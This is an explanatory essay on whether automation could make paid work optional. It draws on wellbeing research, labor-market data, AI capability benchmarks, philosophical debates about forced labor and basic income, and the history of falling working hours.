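# Optional work: how wellbeing could change if automation meant people no longer had to work to live

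## What it would mean for work to be optional

Most adults have to earn money, from a job or a business, to pay for food, housing and nearly everything else. If machines could produce enough without them, work might become optional, meaning that a person could live decently without a job and still find worthwhile work if they wanted it. Work might instead just become hard to get. The best available evidence on how either outcome would affect wellbeing comes from studies of people who already live without a wage, such as lottery winners, retirees and the unemployed.

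The best-known recent forecast of optional work comes from Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot. "My prediction is that work will be optional," he said on a panel at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington on November 19, 2025, putting the horizon at perhaps 10 or 20 years, as Fox Business reported in *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*. He compared a job to a vegetable garden, which some people keep because they like it, even though buying vegetables at the store is much easier. He also guessed that money would eventually stop being relevant if AI and robotics kept improving.

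For work to become optional, Hilotin writes in *Elon Musk*, an article for Gulf News, the world would need much more capable AI, humanoid robots reliable and cheap enough for mass use, a huge expansion of automated manufacturing, and plentiful energy and computing power. Economists doubt the robots most. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune (2026) that AI is getting cheaper while robots remain expensive and highly specialized. She expects each further gain to be harder because engineers have been improving machines since the industrial revolution. Marinescu accepts that full automation will eventually arrive, but disputes when.

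Whenever that happens, somebody will also have to share out what the robots make, as Musk has acknowledged. In a post on April 17, 2026, reported by The Washington Times (2026), he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He argued that the checks would not cause inflation because output would grow far faster than the money supply. His forecast therefore includes a government program, but he has offered few details of how it would work.

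This position is hard to reconcile with a post on X that Musk endorsed in August 2026. According to the post, which was about free grain in ancient Rome, distributing a benefit also distributes dependency and gives political power to whoever controls the distribution. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk*, a hostile commentary for Gizmodo, calls the two positions "obviously in conflict". That slightly overstates the conflict, because the post also blamed the grain dole's trouble on the loss of conquest revenue, and a believer in robots can reply that their output will not run out. The point about power is harder to answer, since it applies equally to a federal check in an automated economy.

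### Needing work and finding it

At the White House on September 29, 2026, Musk predicted an "age of abundance" in which everyone in the world could have better medical care than he has now. A reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job," and Musk replied that jobs have always changed (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). Musk was describing what machines could produce, but the reporter was asking how a person without a wage would get any of it. That is a natural question in a country where many people get health insurance through an employer.

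The word "optional" combines two questions, whether a person needs to work and whether that person can find work. The vegetable garden example makes the second question easy to miss, because a gardener needs only soil and patience, whereas a job requires an employer or a customer who wants what the worker offers. A person might not need a wage and still find that nobody is hiring. Each question can be answered yes or no, which gives four situations.

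| | Can find paid work | Cannot find paid work |
|---|---|---|
| **Must work to live** | An ordinary employee with little savings | An unemployed person without support |
| **Need not work to live** | A lottery winner with a large prize | A person who receives an allowance but may not take a job, such as an asylum seeker in a country that pays their keep and forbids employment |

Only the lottery winner's work is fully optional. The asylum seeker's needs may be met if the allowance is decent, but they can't choose to work. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between possible futures with advanced AI in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review by researchers at Google DeepMind. In one future, material abundance leaves work available but unnecessary, while in another, pervasive automation leads to widespread unemployment.

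Real lives don't fit the table neatly, because the answers to both questions come in degrees. An employee with two years of savings can refuse a bad job for a while, and a 58-year-old engineer who has lost a job may easily find warehouse shifts but never find engineering work again. The table is still useful for seeing what automation does, because automation affects the answer to each question separately.

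Let *u* be a person's yearly unearned income, meaning money that does not depend on working, such as transfers, dividends, inheritances or lottery prizes. Let *m* be the yearly cost of a decent life. A person needs a wage whenever *u* is less than *m*. For most employees, *u* is close to zero.

Suppose machines take over a large share of production. Employers need fewer people for the tasks machines can do, so vacancies shrink and some employees lose their jobs. None of this raises *u*. The employees who lose their jobs move from the top left of the table to the top right, where they need a wage as much as before but cannot get one.

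Automation lowers *m* because goods become cheaper when machines make them, and this is presumably how Musk expects money to end. But a person with no income can afford only what is free. Musk acknowledges that power, electricity and mass will remain constraints. Things that use up scarce inputs tend to keep a price, and so does housing in places where many people want to live. As long as *m* stays above zero, a person whose *u* is zero still needs a wage.

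Many economists would object to an earlier step in the argument, the claim that automation makes work scarcer. Machines have displaced workers for two centuries, and new occupations have appeared. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, although roughly 11 million workers may have to change occupation. If that is right, the displaced workers return, after some retraining and some lost years, to the top left of the table, where people have jobs and need them. Whether or not the new jobs arrive, automation alone leaves people on the top row, still needing to work to live.

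A rise in *u* moves people to the bottom row, and that requires a decision about who gets the proceeds of automation, whether through a public transfer or through shares in the firms that own the machines. Novak points out that American work is far more automated in 2026 than it was in 1826, yet Medicare, Medicaid and food assistance exist because legislators created them. Samuel Solomon, a labor economist at Temple University, similarly told Fortune that even if the need for a universal income is established, finding the political will to provide one is a separate problem.

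Shared income settles only whether people need to work. If machines also do nearly everything that employers would pay for, people with a generous income could be comfortable but unable to get a job. How bad that would be depends on what people get from a job apart from the money.

### Terms for work, income and wellbeing

Paid work is activity that a person does for a wage, a salary or business income. Unpaid productive activity is everything else people do that is useful to someone, such as raising children, nursing a parent, cooking, volunteering or growing vegetables. The two differ only in pay. A nurse and a daughter may do the same things for the same patient, but only the nurse has a job. A society could therefore have very little paid work while its people still did a great deal of unpaid work.

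An income floor is an income that everyone receives whether or not they work. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to each person without conditions, is one form. Unemployment benefit differs because it typically stops when the recipient takes a job and often requires them to look for one. Musk's "universal high income" would be a floor set far above subsistence.

Wellbeing needs more care, because researchers measure several different things under that name. Chan and colleagues sort the measures as follows.

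Daily mood, which psychologists call affective wellbeing, is how good or bad a person feels from hour to hour. Researchers can measure it by asking people to rate their recent emotions on a standard list, or by using the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each.

Life satisfaction, or evaluative wellbeing, is a person's considered judgment of their life as a whole. Researchers can measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal."

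Sense of purpose is the feeling that one's life has direction and that what one does matters. Psychologists treat it as part of eudaimonic wellbeing, which also includes autonomy and personal growth and is named after Aristotle's word for flourishing. Researchers measure it with questionnaires.

Mental health means the absence of distress and disorder. Studies measure it with clinical diagnoses or screening questionnaires such as the twelve-question GHQ-12. Physical health covers bodily functioning, disease and length of life. Chan and colleagues add cognitive health, which matters mostly in studies of retirement. Researchers test it with tasks such as recalling a list of words.

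These measures can give different results for the same person. Chan and colleagues report that losing a job against one's will clearly lowers life satisfaction and harms mental and physical health, while daily mood often stays about the same. This can happen because a mood score adds up how someone feels over the hours of a day, and many people do not much enjoy their hours at work. A life satisfaction score compares a person's whole life with the life they think they ought to have.

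A person's average mood can stay the same while her judgment of her life falls. Suppose an employee spends eight waking hours at work, which she rates 4 out of 10 for enjoyment, and eight at home, which she rates 6, for an average of 5. She then loses her job, and worry makes her time at home less enjoyable, so that all sixteen hours now rate 5. Her average mood is unchanged, but if asked how her life is going, she may well give a much lower answer than she did a year earlier.

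Measures of wellbeing can diverge in a different way after retirement. People who retire by choice generally report high subjective wellbeing (mood and life satisfaction taken together), but Chan and colleagues also find an established risk of cognitive decline and a possible small drop in sense of purpose.

The same group of people can therefore be happier without work by one measure and worse off by another, so either claim means little until whoever makes it names the measure. Data cannot settle which measure should count most, because that is a question about values. Many people seem to care a good deal about purpose. In a US poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

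### Where automation and jobs stand in late 2026

The most direct measure of how much paid work AI can do unaided is the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced in October 2025. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the index consists of 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

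When the index appeared, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November version, Fable 5.2, is better at coding and reasoning, and it produces output up to 30% faster than version 5.1 at a lower price.

Costs matter as well as scores, because an employer will replace a person only if the machine is cheaper for work of the same standard. The 240 projects were worth a little over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. The July test allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project, but the model failed on more than four in five. Dividing the cap by the success rate gives a cost of up to $930 for each acceptable result, not counting the time spent checking the work. If the success rate rose to 40%, the same cap would give a cost of up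 to $375.

A score on the index does not measure the share of jobs that AI can do, for two reasons. First, the index contains only work that a freelancer can deliver as files, so it doesn't cover nursing, plumbing or other manual work, where Marinescu's doubts about robots still apply. Second, a job is more than a series of well-specified projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, the research institute that published the study. None of them, including the two strongest models on Epoch's own general index of capabilities, met the institute's standard for an employee.

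Employment figures show a smaller and less clear change. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an analysis of American white-collar employment by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US. It found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept to its 2005 to 2019 growth path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from workers losing their jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while across the wider economy it hardly moved.

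AI is a plausible cause, and the pattern across industries fits it. However, the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic-era hiring may explain part of the gap. The estimate also assumes that the 2005 to 2019 trend would have continued, and a different starting year would give a different shortfall.

The American public seems to expect the top right of the table more than the bottom left. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October poll of more than 7,300 adults. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on whether AI will speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it will create jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report, found that 27% of U.S. workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points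 in a year.

For now the worry is about the wage itself, because most adults still live on their own wage or that of someone in their household. Even in white-collar work, where a shortfall in jobs has appeared, the number of jobs is about 4.5% below what the old trend predicted.

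## When is a person forced to work?

Because most households live on wages, most adults could not stop working tomorrow even if they wanted to. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether that counts as being forced to work, and whether anyone should object to it. The usual case for making work optional takes a position on both questions. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person who must take a job or go without basic needs is forced to work.
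2. Being forced in this way is bad for that person, or unjust.
3. An income floor removes the force.
4. So a society that can afford an income floor should make work optional.

Economic necessity means having no acceptable way to meet one's needs except by working for pay. The word "acceptable" matters because hardly anyone has literally no alternative to a job. *Basic Income*, an anthology of research on unconditional incomes (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013), reprints an essay in which the philosopher Andrew Levine considers someone who would rather be idle but has no money. That person can work, live on less than subsistence, or break the law. Levine rules out the last two and concludes that need coerces the person into the labor market. Similarly, a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint does not give it freely, even though he could have chosen to be shot.

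### Who does the forcing?

In *Capital Vol. III* (1894), Karl Marx traced part of the pressure to work to nature. He wrote that people in every kind of society have to wrestle with nature to satisfy their wants, and that those wants grow over time, but so does the power to satisfy them. He argued that full freedom begins only beyond this "realm of necessity", in activity people pursue for its own sake, and that it requires a shorter working day.

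Marx traced the rest of the pressure to ownership. Under capitalism, he argued, owners take part of what workers produce and give nothing equivalent in return. He called this forced labor, "no matter how much it may seem to result from free contractual agreement." Automation could in principle relieve people of the struggle with nature, but people who owned no machines would still depend on those who did.

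G. A. Cohen, an Oxford philosopher who reworked many of Marx's arguments, described the problem of ownership in terms of rights and powers. Because the law forbids slavery, everyone has the right not to work for anyone. But in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), Cohen argued that only some people have the power to use that right, and that the rest are forced to work for some person or group.

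Cohen did not think this settles the matter for each individual worker. Some workers escape employment by opening a shop or other small business, and in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, Cohen (1985) defended the claim that there are more such exits than workers trying to use them. He compared the situation to ten people in a locked room with a single key. Whoever uses the key can leave, but the door then locks for good. If nobody tries to use it, each of the ten is free to leave, but they are not free to leave as a group.

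A shopkeeper has escaped an employer but still has to earn a living. To escape that as well, a person needs enough property to live on the income from it. At a 4% return, an income of $40,000 a year takes $1 million of property. A few workers manage this. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher and one of the anthology's editors, argues in it that they could not all do so, because if every worker tried to buy income-producing assets at once, the price of the assets would rise and the return to labor would fall. The locked room is therefore a better analogy for living on property than for shopkeeping.

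Other philosophers deny that need alone can force anyone. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that coercion requires someone who threatens harm to make another person act in a certain way. Even if the threat of starvation drove him to accept a distasteful job at a very low wage from the only man willing to hire him, Hayek wrote, "I am not coerced by him or anybody else." He thought such a predicament affected a person's freedom no differently than a fire or a flood would.

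Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, reached a similar conclusion by appealing to rights. Lecture notes from NYU set out his example of 26 men and 26 women who all rank the members of the other sex in the same order. The most desired man and woman marry each other, then the next most desired pair, and so on, until man Z and woman Z′ can marry only each other or nobody. Nozick held that they still marry voluntarily, because the other fifty were within their rights to marry as they did. By the same reasoning, a worker who must take a job or starve takes it voluntarily, provided that everyone who narrowed the worker's options acted within their rights.

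The example leaves out what makes the worker's case hard, since Z can stay single and still eat. Cohen objected more generally that, on Nozick's account, a rightly imprisoned murderer is not forced to stay in his cell. David Zimmerman, in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), added that if coercion depended on prior rights and wrongs, people would have to settle those before they could say whether wage labor was coercive. By then nobody would care about the answer, even though the dispute was supposed to be about freedom.

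Hayek's view is harder to dismiss, and a defender of optional work can accept much of it. A drought can force a farmer off her land although nobody coerces her. "Forced" in the first premise can likewise mean that a person has few acceptable options, regardless of who or what limited them. On this reading, being forced to work does not imply that anyone has done wrong, so a defender needs a separate argument that it is unjust.

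Hayek also allowed exceptions. He thought the owner of the only spring in an oasis coerces the other settlers if he can make them do anything in return for water. He thought employers can also coerce workers in a mining town or in periods of acute unemployment, by using the threat of dismissal to get things the workers never agreed to. An article from the Mises Institute, which promotes libertarian economics, argues that this is inconsistent. Hayek saw no coercion when a famous artist refuses to paint someone except for a very high fee, and the article argues that he should have seen none in the case of the spring.

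It seems more sensible to keep the exception and ask why it is plausible. People can live without a portrait but not without water, and for someone without property a wage is more like water. Hayek's answer was that a single employer can remove only "one opportunity among many to earn a living". This is a good answer while many employers compete for workers, but it gets weaker as vacancies disappear, which many people expect to happen with automation. Hayek called the mining town and the slump "rare exceptions" in a prosperous competitive society, but a highly automated society could be very prosperous while most people had few employers to choose from.

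### What is wrong with having to work

Someone can be forced to work and not mind. A surgeon who loves surgery but has no savings loses nothing on an ordinary day by having to work. But she cannot refuse to work, and that begins to matter when the hospital changes her hours or her manager turns out to be a bully.

In *Why We Demand an Unconditional Basic Income*, Widerquist (2024) defines freedom as "the effective power to accept or refuse active cooperation with other willing people". His earlier book, *Freedom as the Power to Say No* (2013), calls people who can meet their basic needs only by working for someone else "effectively forced laborers". The power to refuse work is useful even to people who never quit, because an employer who knows that they could quit has to treat them better. Neves and Merrill describe the opposite situation, in which a person who urgently needs a job and has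 few to choose from may have to accept terms that let the employer interfere at will.

Widerquist also answers Hayek's comparison with a flood. In the anthology he imagines a person with no home and no job prospects in Manhattan in 1500, who could build a cabin, gather firewood and fish in the Hudson. In 2000 the same person would not be allowed to put up a shanty or light a fire. People made this change by dividing the land into private property and having governments enforce the boundaries. Nozick accepted that taking land into private ownership must not leave others worse off, but he thought the opportunities of capitalism more than made up for the loss. Widerquist doubts that this is true for everyone.

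The argument shows that poverty in a rich city is not a natural misfortune, but it supports only a modest minimum income. Living off the Hudson was hard, and an income that merely matched that life would be very low by modern standards. Widerquist reaches a larger sum by also counting the lost chance to claim land, a step that is more open to dispute.

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs makes the most influential argument for a generous floor. He starts from "real freedom", the means a person needs to pursue their idea of a good life, whatever it is. He thinks a just society gives strong priority to the people who have the least real freedom. His essay in the anthology concerns two equally talented people. Crazy wants a high income and works hard for it, while Lazy wants little money and a lot of free time.

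Suppose Crazy and Lazy each start with an equal plot of land and may trade it. Crazy wants more than one plot, so she pays Lazy to use his. Lazy now has an income without working, and Van Parijs thinks Crazy has no grounds for complaint, because she is paying for land that was never hers. If a whole society made the same arrangement, each person would receive an equal share of the value of its land and other external wealth.

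Van Parijs estimated that bequests and gifts amounted to 10% to 15% of national income in societies like his, and thought that taxing them could pay for a basic income worth far less than an equal share of that. He therefore added jobs to the list of assets. Firms often pay more than they need to fill a post, because replacing staff is expensive and well-paid employees work harder. Other people with the same skills would do the work for less, so part of the wage is a reward for holding a scarce job. Suppose a post pays $50,000 and a qualified outsider would do it for $42,000. Economists call the $8,000 difference a rent. If 60 out of 100 adults hold such posts, their rents add up to $480,000, or $4,800 per adult. Van Parijs would tax wages to share out this money.

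### Do people who can work owe work?

Many people's first reaction to Lazy is that he is taking advantage of Crazy. The Hawaiian senator Wadsworth Yee reacted the same way to the "welfare hippies" who came to the islands for the beaches and the fairly generous assistance, declaring that there must be "no parasites in paradise". The philosopher Jon Elster made the same objection to an unconditional income, calling it unfair for people who could work to live off the work of others.

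The political philosopher John Rawls built the objection into his theory of justice, which gives priority to the least advantaged. He did not want this group to include people who live on welfare and surf all day off Malibu. In a passage in the anthology, he suggests counting leisure as an advantage alongside income. If the standard working day is eight hours, workers have sixteen hours left over and a surfer has eight more. Rawls treats those extra eight hours as worth as much as everything the worst-off worker gets, so the surfer has no claim to public support. He adds the often forgotten condition that society must make sure fruitful work is generally available.

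Stuart White, a British political theorist, developed the version of the reciprocity argument that most weakens the case for an income floor. He thinks that everyone who is able to should make a decent minimum contribution in return for a decent minimum income, and that anyone who takes the income without contributing exploits those who do. He measures contribution in hours of socially useful work, adjusted for how hard the work is and for any disability, so a cleaner and a surgeon can meet the requirement equally well. He rejects the idea that people should get back what they put in, because that would punish anyone born with less ability.

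Widerquist replies that the rule that people must work to eat is applied inconsistently, because it binds only those without property. An heir can surf all day off Malibu on inherited money. Society could make the rule fair by requiring rich owners to do 40 hours of community service a week, which Widerquist expects most people to find draconian, or by exempting everybody. Widerquist is right about heirs, but this shows only that present arrangements are unfair. White could take the first option and say that heirs owe a contribution too.

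Van Parijs denies that his surfers live off anyone's labor, since they receive only their share of land, inheritances and job rents. His critics say this argument works for people who want a job and can't get one, but not for people who don't want one. David Piachaud, a social policy professor, calls this its fatal flaw, according to a reply published by BIEN, an international network that promotes basic income.

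Gijs Van Donselaar uses Crazy and Lazy's land to make a similar objection in the anthology. Lazy wants to farm a quarter of the land, and Crazy wants to farm the other three quarters. If each of them starts with half, Lazy can charge Crazy for a quarter that Lazy would never have used. Crazy would be better off if Lazy didn't exist, and Lazy would be worse off without Crazy. Van Donselaar calls this relation parasitic, and Van Parijs's scheme permits it. The objection is strong where people differ only in how much they want to work. It is weaker in an economy where many people want more work than they can get, because then Lazy gives up something he might have wanted.

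Catriona McKinnon, in an essay in the same collection, points out that a duty to work can also backfire when jobs are scarce, because an unwilling worker may take a job that somebody else badly wants. If there are ten jobs and fifteen people, five of whom would rather not work, forcing those five to compete can only make things worse for the ten who want jobs.

### If machines do the producing

White explains how far machines would weaken his objection. He imagines five people who arrive on a desert island, work together for ten years and then all die at once. Five new people replace them and find a stock of machines. White thinks the newcomers should treat the machines like the island's natural resources, so each has a claim to an equal share whether or not they work. Nobody alive made the machines, so a newcomer who lives on a share of their value exploits nobody.

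How much this matters depends on how much of the economy is like the island. If natural resources and inherited machines produced 10% of a country's income, equal shares would give each person a tenth of the average income, which is too little to live on. If they produced 70%, equal shares would support everyone comfortably. White thought inherited wealth was far too small to pay for a substantial income floor, which was surely true in 1997. Heavy automation could change that without any change in his principles.

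Automation would not immediately answer the reciprocity objection, which is that idle people live off the labor of others. Living people designed and paid for the newest machines, and White's exemption covers only what past generations left behind. The designers also relied on inherited science, though, and as Levine observes, everyone lives partly off knowledge that earlier generations produced. If machines eventually design and build their own successors, there will be little human labor for idle people to live off. Owners could still complain that others were living off their machines, but that would be a claim about property, which the reciprocity objection does not support.

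Some work would remain, such as sitting with a dying patient or clearing a drain that no robot can reach. White's principle would still apply to this work but would require much less of each person. If a town of 1,000 able adults needed 4,000 hours of work a week, an equal share would be four hours each. The town could ask everyone to do a short stint, or it could pay enough that people chose to do the work. If there were no useful work for a person to do, Rawls's condition would not be met, and that person would have no duty to work.

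Automation weakens Van Parijs's own argument, because the wages he proposes to tax disappear along with the jobs. Suppose the 60 jobs in the earlier example fall to 10, and competition for them raises the rent on each from $8,000 to $20,000. The total rent falls from $480,000 to $200,000, and each adult's share falls from $4,800 to $2,000. An income floor in an automated economy would have to draw on the income of whoever owns the machines.

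### When needs rise and the floor does not

An income floor frees people from having to work only if they can live decently on it. *Basic Income*, edited by Widerquist and others, illustrates how a floor works with a payment of $6,000 a year and a flat tax of one-third on all other income. Someone who earns $6,000 pays $2,000 in tax and has $10,000 in total, and at earnings of $18,000 the tax exactly cancels the payment. Taking a job always raises a person's income, unlike with benefits that stop when work begins. But nobody could live decently in an American city on $6,000. A payment of that size makes a bad job easier to refuse for a few weeks, but after that its recipients need a wage.

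The cost of a decent life also depends on custom. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith gave the example of a linen shirt. He supposed that the Greeks and Romans had lived very comfortably without linen, but in most of Europe in his day, a respectable day laborer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, because people would have taken it as a sign of disgraceful poverty. Smith therefore counted as necessities whatever custom makes it indecent for even the poorest respectable people to lack.

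Smartphones are a modern example. In 2000 nobody needed one, but today a person without one may struggle to apply for a job, see a bank balance or hear from a child's school. Keynes thought the wish to be ahead of other people might have no limit, but Smith's laborer only wants to avoid falling shamefully behind, and a floor ought to satisfy that wish.

Rising standards matter a great deal to whether a society can afford a floor. Let *m* again be the yearly cost of a decent life, and let *y* be the average income per adult before tax. If a flat tax pays for the floor and for nothing else, and people earn as much as before, the tax rate *t* must satisfy

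*t* × *y* = *m*, so *t* = *m* / *y*.

With an average income of $60,000 and a decent life costing $15,000, the rate is 25%. If machines double the average income and a decent life still costs $15,000, the rate falls to 12.5%, and it keeps falling as income grows. But if people's idea of a decent life rises with income, so that it costs $30,000, the rate stays at 25%. Machines make the floor easier to afford only to the extent that the cost of a decent life rises more slowly than average income.

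If a government raised the floor only in line with prices, the tax rate would stay low, but some people would gradually be forced to work again. In the second case, the floor would still pay $15,000, half of what a decent life would then cost, and people without other income would have to earn the rest. This could happen without anyone voting to cut the payment. Tying the floor to average income would prevent this but require a higher tax rate.

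Even a floor that rises with custom is the same for everyone, though people's needs differ. A person who uses a wheelchair and a person in perfect health cannot live equally well on the same amount. Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher who wrote a critical essay for the anthology, thinks Van Parijs is wrong to treat all freedom as equally important, so that the freedom to surf counts as much as freedom from disease. She would give priority to what people need to live as equals, including education and health care, and provide some of it directly instead of in cash.

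An income floor does not remove every kind of pressure to work. Van Parijs himself wants to combine a basic income with a strong work ethic that the public enforces, because more work at a given tax rate means more revenue and a higher payment. Birnbaum (2011), in *Should surfers be ostracized?*, argues against enforcing such an ethic. Someone whose neighbors despise her for staying home may not be free to do so, even if she can afford it.

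The three premises are also not enough to show that society should make work optional, because even a generous income floor cannot make an employer hire anyone.

### Three hard cases

A lawyer who earns $250,000 a year, has no savings and pays $80,000 a year on her mortgage may say that she can't afford to quit. In a country without an income floor she is right, because even if she sold the house she would soon need a wage to eat. She is forced to have a job, though not this particular one. With an adequate floor, she could sell the house, rent a small apartment and live decently without working, so she would not be under economic necessity even if she felt trapped.

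Van Parijs would not raise the lawyer's payment to cover the house, because he holds people responsible for their expensive tastes. *Justifying Basic Income* (1996), a review of his work, points out that this reasoning applies to what people want, not to what they objectively need. If she lives there because her son needs a hospital nearby, paying for the location looks more like a need.

A man who gets unemployment benefit on condition that he looks for work is under economic necessity for as long as the condition lasts. The benefit may cover a decent life, but it stops if he refuses a job, so he cannot use it to live without working. His case also comes closest to meeting Hayek's test, because an official intends to make him apply for jobs and threatens to cut off his income if he doesn't. Hayek held that merely withholding a benefit is not coercion unless the person who withholds it controls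 something essential, but for a man with no savings and no family to help him, the benefit office is rather like the owner of the spring in Hayek's example.

White would probably agree that the man is forced and reply that the requirement is fair, as long as the work on offer is reasonable and he is fit to do it. This is the clearest case in which someone can accept the first premise and reject the second. White's reply depends on there being work to find. If there are no jobs, the condition only obliges the man to send applications that everyone knows are useless, and White's principle does not justify that.

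The last case is a mother caring for a severely disabled child who needs turning every few hours at night. If the floor pays enough for both of them to live on, she is not under economic necessity, and White would have no complaint against her, since she does far more than her bit. But she still can't stop working, because the child needs her whether or not anyone pays her. She also can't easily take a job, even if an employer wants her, so she has little choice about paid work. She needs another person, or perhaps one day a machine she trusts, to take over on some nights.

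## What the long fall in working hours shows

No country has made work optional for most of its adults, but rich countries have already cut working hours a great deal. An American production worker worked about 3,100 hours in 1870, while the average American worker in 2000 worked fewer than 1,900. Machines made it possible for people to work so much less while living so much better. It is harder to say whether people chose to work less as they grew richer or had to fight for shorter hours, and the answer affects what to expect from further automation.

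### Before the factory

Working hours did not start high and fall steadily. In *Stone Age Economics* (1972), the American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society" because they wanted little and could get it without much effort. One of his main examples was the !Kung of southern Africa. The anthropologist Richard Lee had recorded who left a !Kung camp to look for food for four weeks in 1964, and found that adults did so on about two and a half days a week.

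Critics replied that foragers also had to crack nuts, cook, mend tools and carry water and firewood. When Lee later included toolmaking and housework, his total came to a little over 40 hours a week. David Kaplan, who collected the objections in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000), also doubted that the !Kung ate well enough to count as affluent. Foragers probably still worked less than modern employees, who do their own cooking and laundry on top of a 40-hour job, but the gap is much smaller than Sahlins suggested.

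*The working week in manufacturing since 1820*, Gilmore's history for the OECD, gives a range of three to eight hours of work a day for foragers. One reason to be cautious about this range is that the !Kung did not divide their activities into work and everything else, so researchers had to decide what counted as work.

Estimates for farming societies are just as rough. According to *Viewpoint* (2018), a short history of labor and AI, peasants before the industrial revolution worked about 180 days a year and 11 hours a day. That comes to 1,980 hours a year, not far above the American figure for 2000. Gilmore reports that English town workers worked full days, but only 150 to 200 days a year, and quotes the historian Jacques Le Goff's description of medieval labor time as "free of haste, careless of exactitude, unconcerned by productivity." These counts probably miss much of the work that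 villagers did on their own plots and with their own animals.

Industrialization roughly doubled the number of working days. During the industrial revolution, people in England worked over 300 days a year, and Gilmore finds that manufacturing workers in the 19th century worked 60 to 90 hours a week. Factory owners also fixed the hours for starting, eating and stopping, whereas people in the older workshops could come and go as they liked, often with their families working beside them.

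### Where the freed time went

*Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (Huberman and Minns, 2005) gives the best-known figures for the fall since then, covering 14 countries from 1870 to 2000.

| | Hours a year, 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1973 | 2000 | Days off a year, 1870 | Days off a year, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 1,942 | 1,878 | 4 | 20 |
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 1,919 | 1,653 | 14 | 32.5 |
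| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 1,849 | 1,443 | 19 | 36 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 1,808 | 1,463 | 13 | 42.5 |
| Netherlands | 3,274 | 2,942 | 2,233 | 1,709 | 1,352 | 4 | 37.5 |

The columns up to 1929 cover full-time production workers, but those from 1950 show average hours across all workers, including part-timers. Some of the Dutch fall therefore comes from the spread of part-time jobs rather than shorter full-time hours.

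Most of the fall in American working hours between 1870 and 2000 came from a shorter week rather than longer holidays. In 1870 a worker with a 62-hour week and four days off a year worked about 3,180 hours. In 2000 a worker with a 40-hour week and 20 days off worked about 1,920. With only four days off, the later worker would have worked about 2,050 hours, so longer holidays account for roughly 130 of the 1,260 hours saved. The week went from six days of a little over ten hours to five days of eight, and nearly half of the weekly saving came from no longer working on Saturday.

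The two-day weekend is fairly recent, and some countries still debate it. According to Our World in Data, American workers typically had one day off a week from at least the 1880s until around the 1940s. *Jornada de trabalho, produtividade e informalidade* (2026), a study of the Brazilian working week, cites a proposed constitutional amendment to end the six-day week that reached Brazil's Chamber of Deputies in February 2025.

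Holidays mattered more in Europe. Huberman and Minns calculate that Germans' extra days off explain 45% of the gap between German and American annual working hours in 2000.

Annual working hours don't count the years of life in which people do not work at all. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, reports an estimate by Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, that work took up about 30% of a person's life in 1870 and takes up about 10% today. The working year shrank by about 40% over the same period, which alone would have cut the share only to 18%. If Tabarrok's rough figures are right, the other eight points came from people spending fewer of their years at work, mainly because they stopped working in childhood and old age.

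About 18% of American children aged 10 to 15 had jobs in the 1900 census, and fewer than 5% did in the 1930 census. The economic historian Dora Costa estimates that more than three quarters of American men aged 65 and over were in the labor force in 1880, and fewer than one in five in 1990. Retirement is the closest any large society has come to optional work, because a pension gives people an income whether or not they have a job.

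### Wealth, law and unions

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, argue that wealth ended child labor. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human labor as soon as possible, so they have an interest in finding encouraging precedents. In their account, machines on farms and in factories raised output until families no longer depended on their children's wages. Parents then stopped sending children to work, people came to see childhood as a time for school and play, and governments passed bans.

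The American record mostly supports them. Child labor had collapsed before 1938, when Congress passed the first federal restrictions that lasted. Carolyn Moehling's *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (1999) found that state minimum-age laws explained little of the fall between 1880 and 1910. Britain fits less well. In 1833, as Gilmore notes, Parliament limited children under 13 to eight hours of work a day and required two hours of schooling, when most British workers were still very poor.

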